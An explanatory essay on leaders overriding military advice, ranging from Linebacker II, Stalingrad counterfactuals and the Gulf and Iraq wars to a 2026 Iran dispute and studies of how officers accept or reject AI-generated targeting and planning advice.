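The two texts agreed on nearly all the important terms. Under both, American forces would leave and American prisoners would come home. Thieu's government would stay in office, and the United States could keep supplying it. About 150,000 North Vietnamese troops would stay in the South, and a council including communists would work towards elections. Nixon and North Vietnam's prime minister had both approved the October text as a final draft, according to History News Network's *After 50 Years the Truth About the Vietnam Peace Agreement Remains Elusive*.

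The January agreement did contain some improvements for the American side. Tho had made twelve concessions in November and withdrawn nine of them on 4 December. After the bombing he accepted all twelve, together with stricter wording on the demilitarised zone between North and South, but Kissinger told reporters that the text was deliberately unclear about whether the two were separate countries. John Negroponte, one of Kissinger's aides, told friends, "We bombed the North Vietnamese into accepting our concession." On 6 January Nixon had told Kissinger to take the October terms if he could get them, with enough new wording that "we can claim some improvement".

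Negroponte was a little unfair. In early December Hanoi was stalling in the hope that Congress would end the war, and the bombing made waiting much more damaging. By 29 December North Vietnam had run out of anti-aircraft missiles. Le Duan, the North Vietnamese party leader, later admitted that the raids had destroyed the country's economic foundations. Clodfelter rejects the claim that the military's hands were tied, but he considers the bombing a primary reason for the settlement.

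Nixon was under pressure too. On 2 January Democrats in the House of Representatives voted 154 to 75 to cut off funds once American troops and prisoners were safely out. Nixon let Kissinger threaten Hanoi with more bombing but warned him privately that it was not "a viable option". Asselin (2002) argues in *A Bitter Peace* that both governments signed under duress. His account fits the peace terms better than LeMay's claim that four or five more days would have finished the war. By 27 December the air force was running short of worthwhile targets, and Congress was about to meet.

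Thieu also had to sign. Ambrose thinks the bombing was really meant to persuade him, since he, not Hanoi, had rejected the October draft. Nixon promised him that the United States would respond with "full force" if the North broke the agreement, and threatened to end all aid if he refused to sign. Public outrage at the bombing made the threat more believable, because Congress was unlikely to keep paying for a war that Thieu was prolonging. Johnson had no such ally to win over in 1965.

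### Why 1965 was different

Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, gives the main reply to the air commanders. The communist forces Johnson faced needed very few supplies from outside South Vietnam. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded with more than 100,000 soldiers, supported by tanks and heavy artillery, so bombing its supply lines finally made sense.

Nixon responded with the first Linebacker campaign, from May to October 1972. American aircraft dropped about 150,000 tons of bombs on the North, many times the tonnage dropped in December, and mined Haiphong and the other ports for the first time. The eleven days of Linebacker II came after five months of heavy attack, preparation that an eleven-day campaign in 1965 would not have had.

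Historians disagree about what the earlier campaign achieved. Clodfelter argues that it and the South Vietnamese army's resistance forced Hanoi to negotiate in October. *Breaker of Armies*, an article in *International Security*, calls both Linebackers "rather ineffective" and gives most of the credit to aircraft that attacked the invading troops directly. The timing offers some support for this second view, because the invasion had stalled by June, while the North was still living partly off its stockpiles.

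Nixon also had much less reason than Johnson to fear a wider war. He visited China in February 1972 and Moscow in May, and both governments wanted better relations with Washington more than they wanted to protect Hanoi from bombing. Tho later told French communists that Hanoi had considered a strong American response but ruled it out in a year of summits and a presidential election.

Above all, Nixon was asking Hanoi for less than Johnson had. Johnson wanted it to give up the war in the South and leave a stable, independent country there, while Nixon wanted to withdraw, recover the prisoners and keep Saigon from falling at once. In January 1973 North Vietnam could stop the bombing by signing an agreement that left its army in place, ready to fight again. In 1965 it would have had to abandon its main national aim, and even then the Viet Cong might have fought on without it. Robert Pape, quoted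 by Weapons and Warfare, found no evidence that a concentrated attack in 1965 would have produced better results than the heavier raids of 1967.

Kamps gives the best reply in defence of the claim that the military's hands were tied. He points out that 85 per cent of the North's military imports came by sea, mostly through Haiphong, which the Joint Chiefs had wanted to mine. He argues that Johnson's refusal let the Soviet Union and China equip the army of some 18 divisions that eventually conquered the South. If he is right, early bombing might have been worthwhile even without stopping the guerrillas, because it could have kept North Vietnam from building the force that invaded in 1972 and 1975.

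This argument is better than LeMay's, but it holds only if the blockade would have worked for years. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024) cites a Defense Department estimate from February 1967 that mining and unrestricted bombing would cut the North's import capacity from 17,200 tons a day to 7,200, still more than the North was importing. Tanks and heavy guns might have been harder to bring in by road and rail than rice, and Kamps could fairly say that nobody tested the estimate. But bombing the railways from China would have been much riskier in 1965 than in 1972.

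Haig's version has Nixon acting in 1969. Nixon did have a plan that autumn, called Duck Hook, to mine the ports and bomb 29 targets, including the Red River dikes, in four days of intense attacks. But he dropped it, largely because huge protests were expected. Although he later boasted that, unlike Johnson, he had "the will in spades", public opinion had limited him too.

### Strategic Air Command's routes

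Other airmen tied the B-52 crews' hands in December 1972. The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), whose main task was nuclear war. SAC's headquarters, near Omaha, Nebraska, chose the tactics and the routes over the defended area, according to *Linebacker II*, a study for the Air War College (Teixeira, 1990). On the first three nights the bombers came in three waves, hours apart, from the same direction and at nearly the same heights. After bombing they all made the same turn, which took them back over the defences.

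General Gerald Johnson, whose Eighth Air Force on Guam had to carry out the plan, had sent SAC a different one in August. One of his officers recalled that he "blew his cork" when SAC would not change the direction of attack. His staff expected losses well above the 3 per cent that SAC predicted. SAC also forbade pilots to dodge missiles on the bombing run, and a wing commander on Guam threatened to court-martial anyone who broke formation to do so.

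SAC had reasons for these rules. Aircraft in formation could jam enemy radar together and were less likely to collide, and a steady approach made the bombing more accurate. Accuracy mattered politically because Nixon feared that heavy civilian deaths would damage his new relations with Moscow and Beijing. But neither he nor the Joint Chiefs chose the routes. Moorer said afterwards that SAC's officers "were not told how to do the job; they were told what to do".

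Missiles brought down three B-52s on the first night. Strategic Air Command needed 42 hours to plan a mission, so it could not change the second night's routes. It lost no bombers that night, and the planners took this as proof that the routes were sound. On the third night it lost six out of 99. Nixon agreed with the crews against the headquarters, and was furious that the bombers kept flying over "the same targets at the same times".

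SAC then cut the number of bombers, moved the raids away from Hanoi for a few days and gave the units in the field more say in the planning. On 26 December, 120 B-52s struck ten targets from several directions within 15 minutes, and two were lost. By Clodfelter's nightly figures, eleven B-52s were lost in about 350 sorties on the first four nights and four in the remaining 380 or so. The new tactics probably explain much of the improvement, though some of the later targets were easier and the defenders were running out of missiles.

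Officers had also limited themselves during Rolling Thunder. The air force and navy were competing over sortie counts, and during a bomb shortage in 1966 they kept their counts up by sending out aircraft with partial loads. This put more crews in danger than were needed to deliver the bombs. Clodfelter describes a navy pilot who had to attack a major bridge with only his cannon.

### From Reagan to the Gulf

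Ronald Reagan brought into national politics the claim that the military's hands had been tied. In August 1980, as a presidential candidate, he told a veterans' convention that Vietnam had been "a noble cause", and that Americans should never again die in a war "our government is afraid to let them win". In February 1981, as president, he said that the soldiers had come home without a victory because they had been "denied permission to win".

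His Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, turned the complaint into conditions for going to war. In November 1984, a year after a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, he set out six tests. The United States should send troops into combat only for a vital interest, and then with enough force to win. It should have clear political and military objectives and keep checking that its forces matched them. It should also have reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress, and fight only as a last resort. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, thought tests this strict would prevent the limited uses of force that diplomacy sometimes needs.

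General Colin Powell, who had been Weinberger's military assistant and became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1989, is associated with a similar doctrine. It stresses a clear aim and decisive force, though he warned against treating it as a fixed list of rules. Neither man's conditions give generals a free hand. A government cannot keep checking whether its forces match its aims without asking what the forces are doing. By Weinberger's tests, Johnson should probably have stayed out of Vietnam altogether, which was not what Sharp had wanted.

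On 16 January 1991, as the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait began, President George H. W. Bush promised that American troops would not have to fight "with one hand tied behind their back". He largely left the choice of targets to his commanders, and the coalition won after less than six weeks of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting. Many Americans took the victory as proof that civilian limits on the military had been a mistake in Vietnam. The war was a poor test of what bombing could have done to guerrillas in 1965, because Iraq had a conventional army in open desert and no great power willing to protect it.

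Civilians also intervened more than Bush's promise suggests. In October 1990 the staff of General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, brought the White House a plan to attack straight into the Iraqi defences with a single army corps. Schwarzkopf had warned that he lacked the troops for anything better. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, disliked the plan, and Cheney had a small group in the Pentagon work on an attack further west. Schwarzkopf thought its plan impractical. But Bush gave him a second corps, and in February 1991 the main attack went round the Iraqis' western flank. The civilians' probing had exposed the first plan's weakness and helped to get Schwarzkopf the troops he needed.

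Cheney came closer to overriding the military in January, when Iraq began firing Scud missiles at Israel. Schwarzkopf considered the missiles militarily unimportant, but Cheney insisted on a much larger effort to find the launchers. The air force's later survey of the war, which Eliot Cohen directed, found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher. Iraq did fire fewer missiles as the war went on, and Israel stayed out, which helped keep Arab states in the coalition. Bush's appeals also helped persuade Israel to stay out. The hunt was probably a poor use of aircraft in military terms, but Cheney had a sound political reason for it.

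A general, Colin Powell, imposed one of the tightest limits on the bombing. On 13 February 1991 American aircraft hit a bunker in Baghdad that planners believed was a command post, and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. Powell then began reviewing targets in the city himself, and attacks there almost stopped for some days.

Bush ended the war on 28 February on Powell's recommendation, and Schwarzkopf agreed. They believed they had trapped the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, but a large part of it escaped. On 3 March Schwarzkopf met Iraqi generals at Safwan to settle the military terms of the ceasefire, with little political guidance from Washington. The Iraqis asked to fly helicopters because the coalition had destroyed so many bridges, and he agreed, even to armed ones. Saddam Hussein's government used them that month against rebels in the south and north of the country.

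## How to judge whether an override caused a disaster

Anyone who blames a disaster on an override is claiming that following the advice would have prevented the disaster or made it smaller. This claim is counterfactual, like LeMay's claim that the United States could have won in Vietnam in any two-week period, or Stolfi's that Germany could have taken Moscow in 1941 and won. Nobody can test such claims by fighting the war again, and the historian E. H. Carr dismissed arguments of this kind as parlour games.

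Since the 1990s political scientists have tried to make counterfactuals more rigorous. Fearon, in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), argued that researchers with few cases and many possible causes have to use them. In 1996 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, published a set of rules for separating sound counterfactuals from convenient ones. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, revised and extended those rules.

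### Tests for a counterfactual

Tetlock and Belkin wanted counterfactuals to change as little of history as possible. A missed shot at Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 is a good starting point, because the assassin could easily have failed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad one, because whatever had made it democratic would have changed much else. For the same reason, a choice a leader nearly made is a better starting point than one whose consequences he thought unacceptable.

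The writer's other assumptions also have to be consistent with each other. The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to work out how America would have grown without railways, and supposed that cars would have arrived earlier. Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways.

The next thing to check is the path from the changed decision to the result. Evidence from similar events must support each step, and a short path is safer than a long one because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a path has four steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a 24 per cent chance.

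Finally, even if the leader had decided differently, the enemy's reaction or some other event might have led to the same outcome. In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and Johnson responded by bombing the North. McGeorge Bundy did not think the attack had made much difference. "Pleikus are like streetcars," he said, meaning that another would soon have come along. Levy also cites Frank Harvey, who concludes in his study of the 2003 Iraq war that Al Gore would probably have invaded too if he had won the presidency in 2000.

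Researchers are still developing the counterfactual method. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) applied it to a current dispute in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*. *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* (2025) treats a historical cause as a dependency between variables. By that definition, Hitler's order caused the loss of Sixth Army only if a different order would have changed the outcome.

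### A breakout from Stalingrad in November 1942

Suppose that early on 24 November Hitler had allowed Paulus to break out, and Sixth Army had attacked south-west towards Kotelnikovo, where the Fourth Panzer Army was trying to re-form. The claim to test is that at least half of the roughly 250,000 trapped men would have reached German lines.

The German commanders took the option of a breakout seriously. According to Hayward, the corps commanders met on 22 November, set their attack for the 25th and began moving troops, with Weichs's agreement but before Paulus knew. Hitler, however, was far from agreeing. A smaller change to events would be Jeschonnek asking for a day to check his figures before telling Hitler that an airlift could work. But when Jeschonnek did take back his assurance, Hitler ignored him. A breakout is therefore a fair comparison for measuring the harm done by Hitler's order,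 though it did not come close to happening.

A fair test of the decision to hold Stalingrad must also assume that Army Group A stayed in the Caucasus as long as it actually did. If Hitler had been willing to give up Stalingrad, he might well have been willing to leave the Caucasus early too, and the test could not then separate the benefits of the two decisions.

A shortage of fuel and transport would have forced most of the army to break out on foot. On 20 November the divisions Paulus had sent west across the Don could not manoeuvre properly because they were short of petrol, according to *Thrust And Counterthrust*. The army's main dumps, workshops and vehicle parks lay between the Don and the Chir, in the area Soviet tanks had just driven through. Seydlitz reported that his corps had practically no fuel left and that its horses would die within days. On 25 November aircraft brought in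 only 75 tons of supplies in total. Weichs wanted a breakout but expected heavy losses, especially of equipment. Pickert was more hopeful and thought his men could carry their 160 light anti-aircraft guns across the steppe.

Kotelnikovo was roughly eighty miles from the pocket. At ten miles a day, which is optimistic for an army fighting on every side, the march would have taken eight days. Seydlitz wrote that his divisions had on average four days' bread and a week's supply of some other food. German positions on the lower Chir were about half as far away, but to reach them the army would have had to cross the Don and attack Soviet troops on higher ground.

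Sixth Army also had few men to do the fighting. It had 66,500 front-line infantry in mid-October and 25,000 by 21 December. The late November figure was probably in between, so a small part of the army would have had to open the way and protect everyone else.

The Soviets had closed the ring only on 23 November, so they had had little time to dig in, and they were slow to push on towards Kotelnikovo. But most of their troops in the area were already around the pocket and could have attacked the marching German columns from both sides. Second Guards Army, which Stalin later used to stop Manstein's relief attack, was still in reserve in late November. It was arriving by the time Manstein and Paulus discussed a breakout in December, which is a good argument for breaking out at once.

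Other German breakouts offer some evidence about the odds of a successful breakout from Stalingrad. At Korsun in Ukraine, in February 1944, well over half of nearly 60,000 surrounded men escaped, almost all without their heavy weapons. Six weeks later the First Panzer Army, with around 200,000 men, fought its way out of a larger encirclement in under two weeks. Its commander, Hans Hube, had been one of the five corps commanders who wanted to break out of Stalingrad. But Hube had a fresh SS panzer corps coming to meet him, while in November 1942 Paulus had only the beaten remains of the Fourth Panzer Army.

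**The Caucasus.** A successful breakout would also have freed the Soviet armies around Stalingrad to go elsewhere, most obviously to Rostov. *Stalingrad, Finale* puts the nearest Soviet troops about 150 miles from Rostov, while the far end of Army Group A was 350 miles away. On 2 December Stalin approved an offensive to take Rostov and cut off the German armies to the south. By Vasilevsky's account, the Stavka scaled it back on 13 December, the day after Manstein attacked towards Stalingrad, though Zhukov said the Stavka had decided to do so in November. With no pocket to guard, Stalin might have kept to the larger plan.

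The Germans would have gained troops as well. Hitler had promised Manstein four panzer and six infantry divisions, most of which could not arrive before December. Manstein could have used them to defend Rostov instead of trying to reach Paulus. The survivors of Sixth Army could have helped too, but not much until they had new guns and vehicles.

A breakout in the last week of November would therefore probably have saved tens of thousands of men, and perhaps more than half of the army. Germany lost nearly all of them anyway, so even a breakout with heavy losses would have been better for Sixth Army. Whether it would have improved the German position in the south by January is much less clear, so the evidence supports blaming Hitler's order for the destruction of the army but not for the loss of the campaign.

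### Hindsight, outcomes and selection

People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Before Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various outcomes were. When asked after the trips to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

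It makes Seydlitz look wiser than he was. He was probably right to recommend a breakout, but the army he expected to last only a few days held out for ten weeks.

Outcome bias is a slightly different mistake, in which people judge a decision by its result and not by what the person deciding could have known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students to rate a doctor's thinking in deciding to go ahead with a risky heart operation. The students gave higher ratings when told the patient had lived than when told the patient had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Hitler made the same mistake when he judged his own halt order by its result.

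The selection of cases can distort the record even if people judge every case correctly. Imagine 100 disputes between leaders and commanders. The leader overrides the advice in 30 and defers to it in 70, and each choice leads to disaster 20 per cent of the time. If people later remember five of the six override disasters but only three of the 14 deferral disasters, overrides will account for five of the eight remembered disasters, even though they were no more likely than deferrals to end in disaster.

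| | Overrides | Deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 30 | 70 |
| Disasters | 6 | 14 |
| Disasters that history remembers | 5 | 3 |
| True disaster rate | 20% | 20% |
| Rate based on remembered disasters | 17% | 4% |

In this imaginary world, overriding and deferring are equally dangerous, and deferring led to most of the disasters overall. But overrides led to five of the eight famous ones, or 63 per cent. A reader who knows only about those eight and how many disputes there were will think overriding is about four times as dangerous as deferring.

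The numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is likely because overruled advisers such as Halder and Sharp have a strong motive to write. When a leader accepts bad advice, the leader and the adviser share the blame, and neither has much reason to bring it up.

Leaders do not override their commanders at random, so even complete records would not settle whether an override caused a disaster. Hitler issued most of his orders to hold when his armies were already losing, so disaster would often have followed whatever he ordered. A leader who overrules commanders only when he is unusually sure of himself might have a much better record, but that would not show that other leaders should overrule theirs more often.

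### The criticism of Cohen

Cohen's *Supreme Command* has the same problem in reverse, since all four of its leaders won. To show that questioning their generals helped them win, Cohen would also need to look at leaders who questioned theirs just as closely and lost, and at leaders who left their generals alone and won. Hitler, for example, argued with his staff about details almost every day and lost. Churchill behaved in 1915 and 1940 much as he did later, with worse results.

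Cohen does discuss some less successful leaders. In a chapter on leadership without genius, he argues that Johnson and McNamara questioned their generals too little about the strategy of attrition in South Vietnam, although they watched the bombing closely. This is a reasonable reading, but whenever a leader loses, Cohen can say he asked too few questions or the wrong ones. To avoid this, he would have to say, before looking at who won, what counts as enough questioning.

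In Foreign Affairs in 2007, the political scientist Michael Desch made the more practical objection that civilians with Cohen's view of their role had intruded too far into military planning. President George W. Bush had reportedly read *Supreme Command* in the summer before the invasion of Iraq. Desch wanted to return to something like Huntington's division of labour. Peter Feaver, who had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, later put Cohen among the "civilian supremacists", who worry most about leaders deferring too much to the military, as opposed to the "professional supremacists", who worry most about leaders ignoring military advice.

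Desch's criticism may itself reflect outcome bias, since he wrote it when the war was going very badly. The objection to Cohen's choice of cases is stronger, but it does not refute the whole book. Cohen was attacking the belief that civilians always do harm when they get involved in military details, and one good counterexample disproves that.

### Studies of many wars

Statistical studies can include the losers. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) found that, in wars between states since 1816, democracies won 93 per cent of those they started, compared with about 60 per cent for dictatorships. Reiter and Stam argued that this was mainly because elected leaders avoid wars they expect to lose, since voters can punish them, and because soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative. If the first reason is right, democracies win partly because they pick easier wars,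 so their record is weak evidence of how well they run them.

Alexander Downes challenged the result in 2009. Reiter and Stam had left out draws, and so excluded some wars that democracies failed to win. They had also grouped states that joined a war later with those that began it. When Downes changed both, democracies no longer had a statistically significant advantage.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) helps explain why some dictatorships fight well by comparing North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq during their war of 1980–88. Dictators who feared a coup tended to promote loyal men, limit training, keep decisions to themselves and stop officers from talking to one another, and their armies fought worse. Saddam Hussein loosened some of these controls after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, and two years later his army retook it in about two days. This comparison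 holds the country and ruler constant, but by 1988 Iraq also had more weapons and Iran was exhausted.

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost studied the advice leaders get before a conflict, using data on national security institutions around the world since 1946 and detailed case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Jost found that leaders miscalculated less when their officials had regular access to them and shared information with one another. Many leaders still avoid this arrangement because well-informed officials who talk to each other are better able to threaten them. Stalin's relations with his generals fit this pattern fairly well.

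Jason Lyall found another cause of poor performance in *Divided Armies* (2020), which covers 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Armies that relied on soldiers from groups their own state had mistreated suffered more desertion and did worse in battle. A comparison of leaders who overrode their commanders with those who did not would have to allow for such differences between their armies.

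None of these researchers counted overrides, so their work cannot show whether overriding military advice is more dangerous than deferring to it. Ideally, chance would determine which leaders overrode advice. Levy cites a study close to this ideal, though it tests the effect of losing a leader. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, a difference largely due to luck, and found that the killings affected the likelihood of war. Chance does not separate overriding from deferring in the same way. The studies by Talmadge and Jost support a narrower conclusion, that leaders and armies do worse when fear or bad organisation blocks the flow of information. This happened at Stalingrad, where nobody would put Richthofen's call through to Hitler.

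### Iraq in 2003 and 2007

Bush rejected senior military advice about Iraq twice, with apparently opposite results. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that occupying the country would probably take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, called estimates of that size "wildly off the mark". The United States invaded with far fewer, and within months it was fighting an insurgency.

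The Shinseki case is less clear than many people think when they describe it as civilians ignoring a general who was right. General Tommy Franks, not Shinseki, commanded the invasion, and he had accepted a smaller force after months of pressure from Rumsfeld. A larger force could have guarded more ammunition dumps and prevented some of the looting. But it would also have faced the several hundred thousand men who lost their jobs when the American administrator in Baghdad dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003, and the US Army would have struggled to keep a force that size in Iraq for several years. More troops would probably have made the first year less violent, but there might still have been an insurgency.

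By the end of 2006 Iraq was close to civil war. General George Casey, the commander there, and General John Abizaid, his superior, opposed a large reinforcement because they thought it would make the Iraqis more dependent. The Joint Chiefs were also doubtful, partly because of the strain on the army and the Marines. In January 2007 Bush ordered five more brigades to Iraq, nearly 30,000 troops including support units, and replaced Casey with General David Petraeus. Bush overrode the responsible commanders, but he had some military support. General Raymond Odierno, who ran daily operations in Iraq, wanted more troops, and so did Jack Keane, a retired general whom the White House consulted.

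Iraq Body Count recorded about 26,000 civilian deaths in 2007 and about 10,000 in 2008. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tested possible explanations for the drop in a 2012 article, using local records of violence and 70 interviews with coalition officers. They concluded that it took both the surge of American troops and a revolt by many Sunni tribes against al-Qaeda. Earlier tribal revolts had failed when there were too few American troops to protect the tribes, and without the revolt the extra troops would probably not have been enough.

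So Bush's override probably helped, but he was also lucky with the tribes. Islamic State's capture of Mosul in 2014 does not show that the surge failed, although some critics said so, because the American withdrawal, the Syrian civil war and the Iraqi government's treatment of Sunnis all came in between.

We can also compare Bush's two decisions without looking at their results. In 2006 his staff spent months reviewing the strategy, and he heard the commanders' objections and several rival plans before he chose. In 2003 his administration had put far less work into planning the occupation than the invasion, and Wolfowitz publicly dismissed Shinseki's estimate within two days. The 2006 decision would still have been better prepared even if the tribes had stayed with al-Qaeda.

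### The objections over Iran in August 2026

A more recent dispute has no clear outcome yet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026), a classified book of orders dated 14 August kept some of the American forces fighting Iran in the Middle East through September and others into 2027. The commanders responsible for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America, and the head of the navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, each recorded a "non-concur", which meant that they formally disagreed with Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth but would carry out the order. Caudle warned that barely a quarter of the navy's destroyers were ready to deploy. The heads of the army and air force agreed to the extension but said it carried significant risk.

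The report relies on unnamed people who described the document, and the Pentagon publicly disputed the coverage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon furious over military recommendation leak regarding Iran war*. If the account is accurate, Hegseth overrode four senior officers. That does not make it overreach, because three of them were defending the needs of their own regions and someone above them had to decide where to send the ships.

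It will be hard to judge, even later, whether Hegseth decided well. The officers may look alarmist if no other crisis breaks out while the ships are away, and Hegseth may look reckless if one does, but neither outcome would show whether the risk was worth taking. Historians will at least have the objections the officers wrote down before anyone knew how the war would end, as they do with Zhukov's advice before Kursk.

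## AI advice in military headquarters, 2020–26

The war with Iran was the first in which the American military used AI to select targets on a large scale, according to reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. AI military advice means assessments, plans, target lists or recommended courses of action that AI systems produce wholly or partly. Most of it passes through several officers before a politician sees it.

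### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Democracy Now!. From 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the system in a series of exercises. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that twenty people in the corps, using Maven, could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

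The current version, the Maven Smart System, puts radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one map. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers can ask it for targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. It then suggests which unit should attack each target, from what direction and with which weapons. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's language model, which scans and summarises documents. NATO bought its own version of Maven for its operational command in March 2025.

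By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Johnson could review a few hundred targets in North Vietnam over his Tuesday lunches, but no president could review 340 a day.

Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. The planning staff then turn the target database into a war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into orders for air units (Defense One, 2026). So analysts and targeting officers see the Maven software's recommendations, and their commander sees a map or a ranked list. A president or defence secretary probably sees a briefing the staff have written from that map or list, and by then it may be hard to tell which parts came from software.

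Even the company that supplies an AI model may not know how the military is using it. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published by Defense One, reports that Anthropic's officials learned only afterwards that military planners had used Claude for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. Just before the war with Iran, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Hours later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, takes this from a Wall Street Journal report and adds that the Pentagon would need months to remove Claude from its systems.

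### The War College exercise of July 2025

On 18 July 2025 officers on a staff course at the US Army War College played a war game set in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games. The players asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

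*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game in which the players built on a plan that looked sound but ignored the limits on their team's resources. Thirty minutes into the game, they realised it would not work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost.

Psychologists would call this remark an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The game also shows anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they hear.

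This was a single game with one team, and the most striking evidence is one remark by one player. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They do not compare the team with one given an equally flawed plan by a respected colonel, and officers might well have anchored on that plan too. GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and later models may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

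In another exercise at the start of that month, student strategists advised on a Chinese cyberattack. They did not simply follow Donovan's first recommendation, and their final proposal was far less aggressive. But neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot come up with anything its prompt and training do not suggest. One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the students made it too.

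### Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a controlled test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same test in 2022.

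In the paper's main comparison, the cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time and the public 11.6 per cent. It made almost no difference to the cadets whether the advice came from a machine or a person, but they switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that it was still in training (4.6 per cent). In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may explain it.

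A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task, and so had less reason to take advice on it. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The cadets were also students of about 22 who had volunteered for a few bonus marks, and neither group faced an enemy.

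Officers can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is known to be more reliable. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found strong evidence of it among Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 people, according to the abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were most reluctant to follow the AI when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations made participants less reluctant to follow them and more thoughtful about them.

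Some reports from Gaza seem to conflict with this. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of soldiers approving strikes within seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of certainty its commanders had chosen to accept. People may also take more care when they know researchers are studying them.

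Other studies also disagree. The Australian Army Research Centre put people through realistic simulations involving lethal force and found that they did not necessarily take the AI's data into account at all. Researchers at the Wharton business school, however, found that people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The task probably matters a good deal, since a planner with a plausible draft and a deadline has much less reason to hesitate than someone deciding whether to approve a strike that could kill civilians.

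None of these experiments tested political leaders. The closest in subject was Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), which surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about using AI for strategic decisions. But it measured what shaped their trust, and people do not always act on the attitudes they report.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a false intelligence report prepared with AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and nobody has confirmed the incident on the record.

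Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot's answer, which combined public information with classified intercepts, was that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military like any other. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

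One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The source was guessing how China would have reacted, and boarding a merchant ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. The second use of AI is the more useful detail, because the standard format hid how weak the first answer was. Officers who received the report had no obvious reason to treat it differently from one that several analysts had checked.

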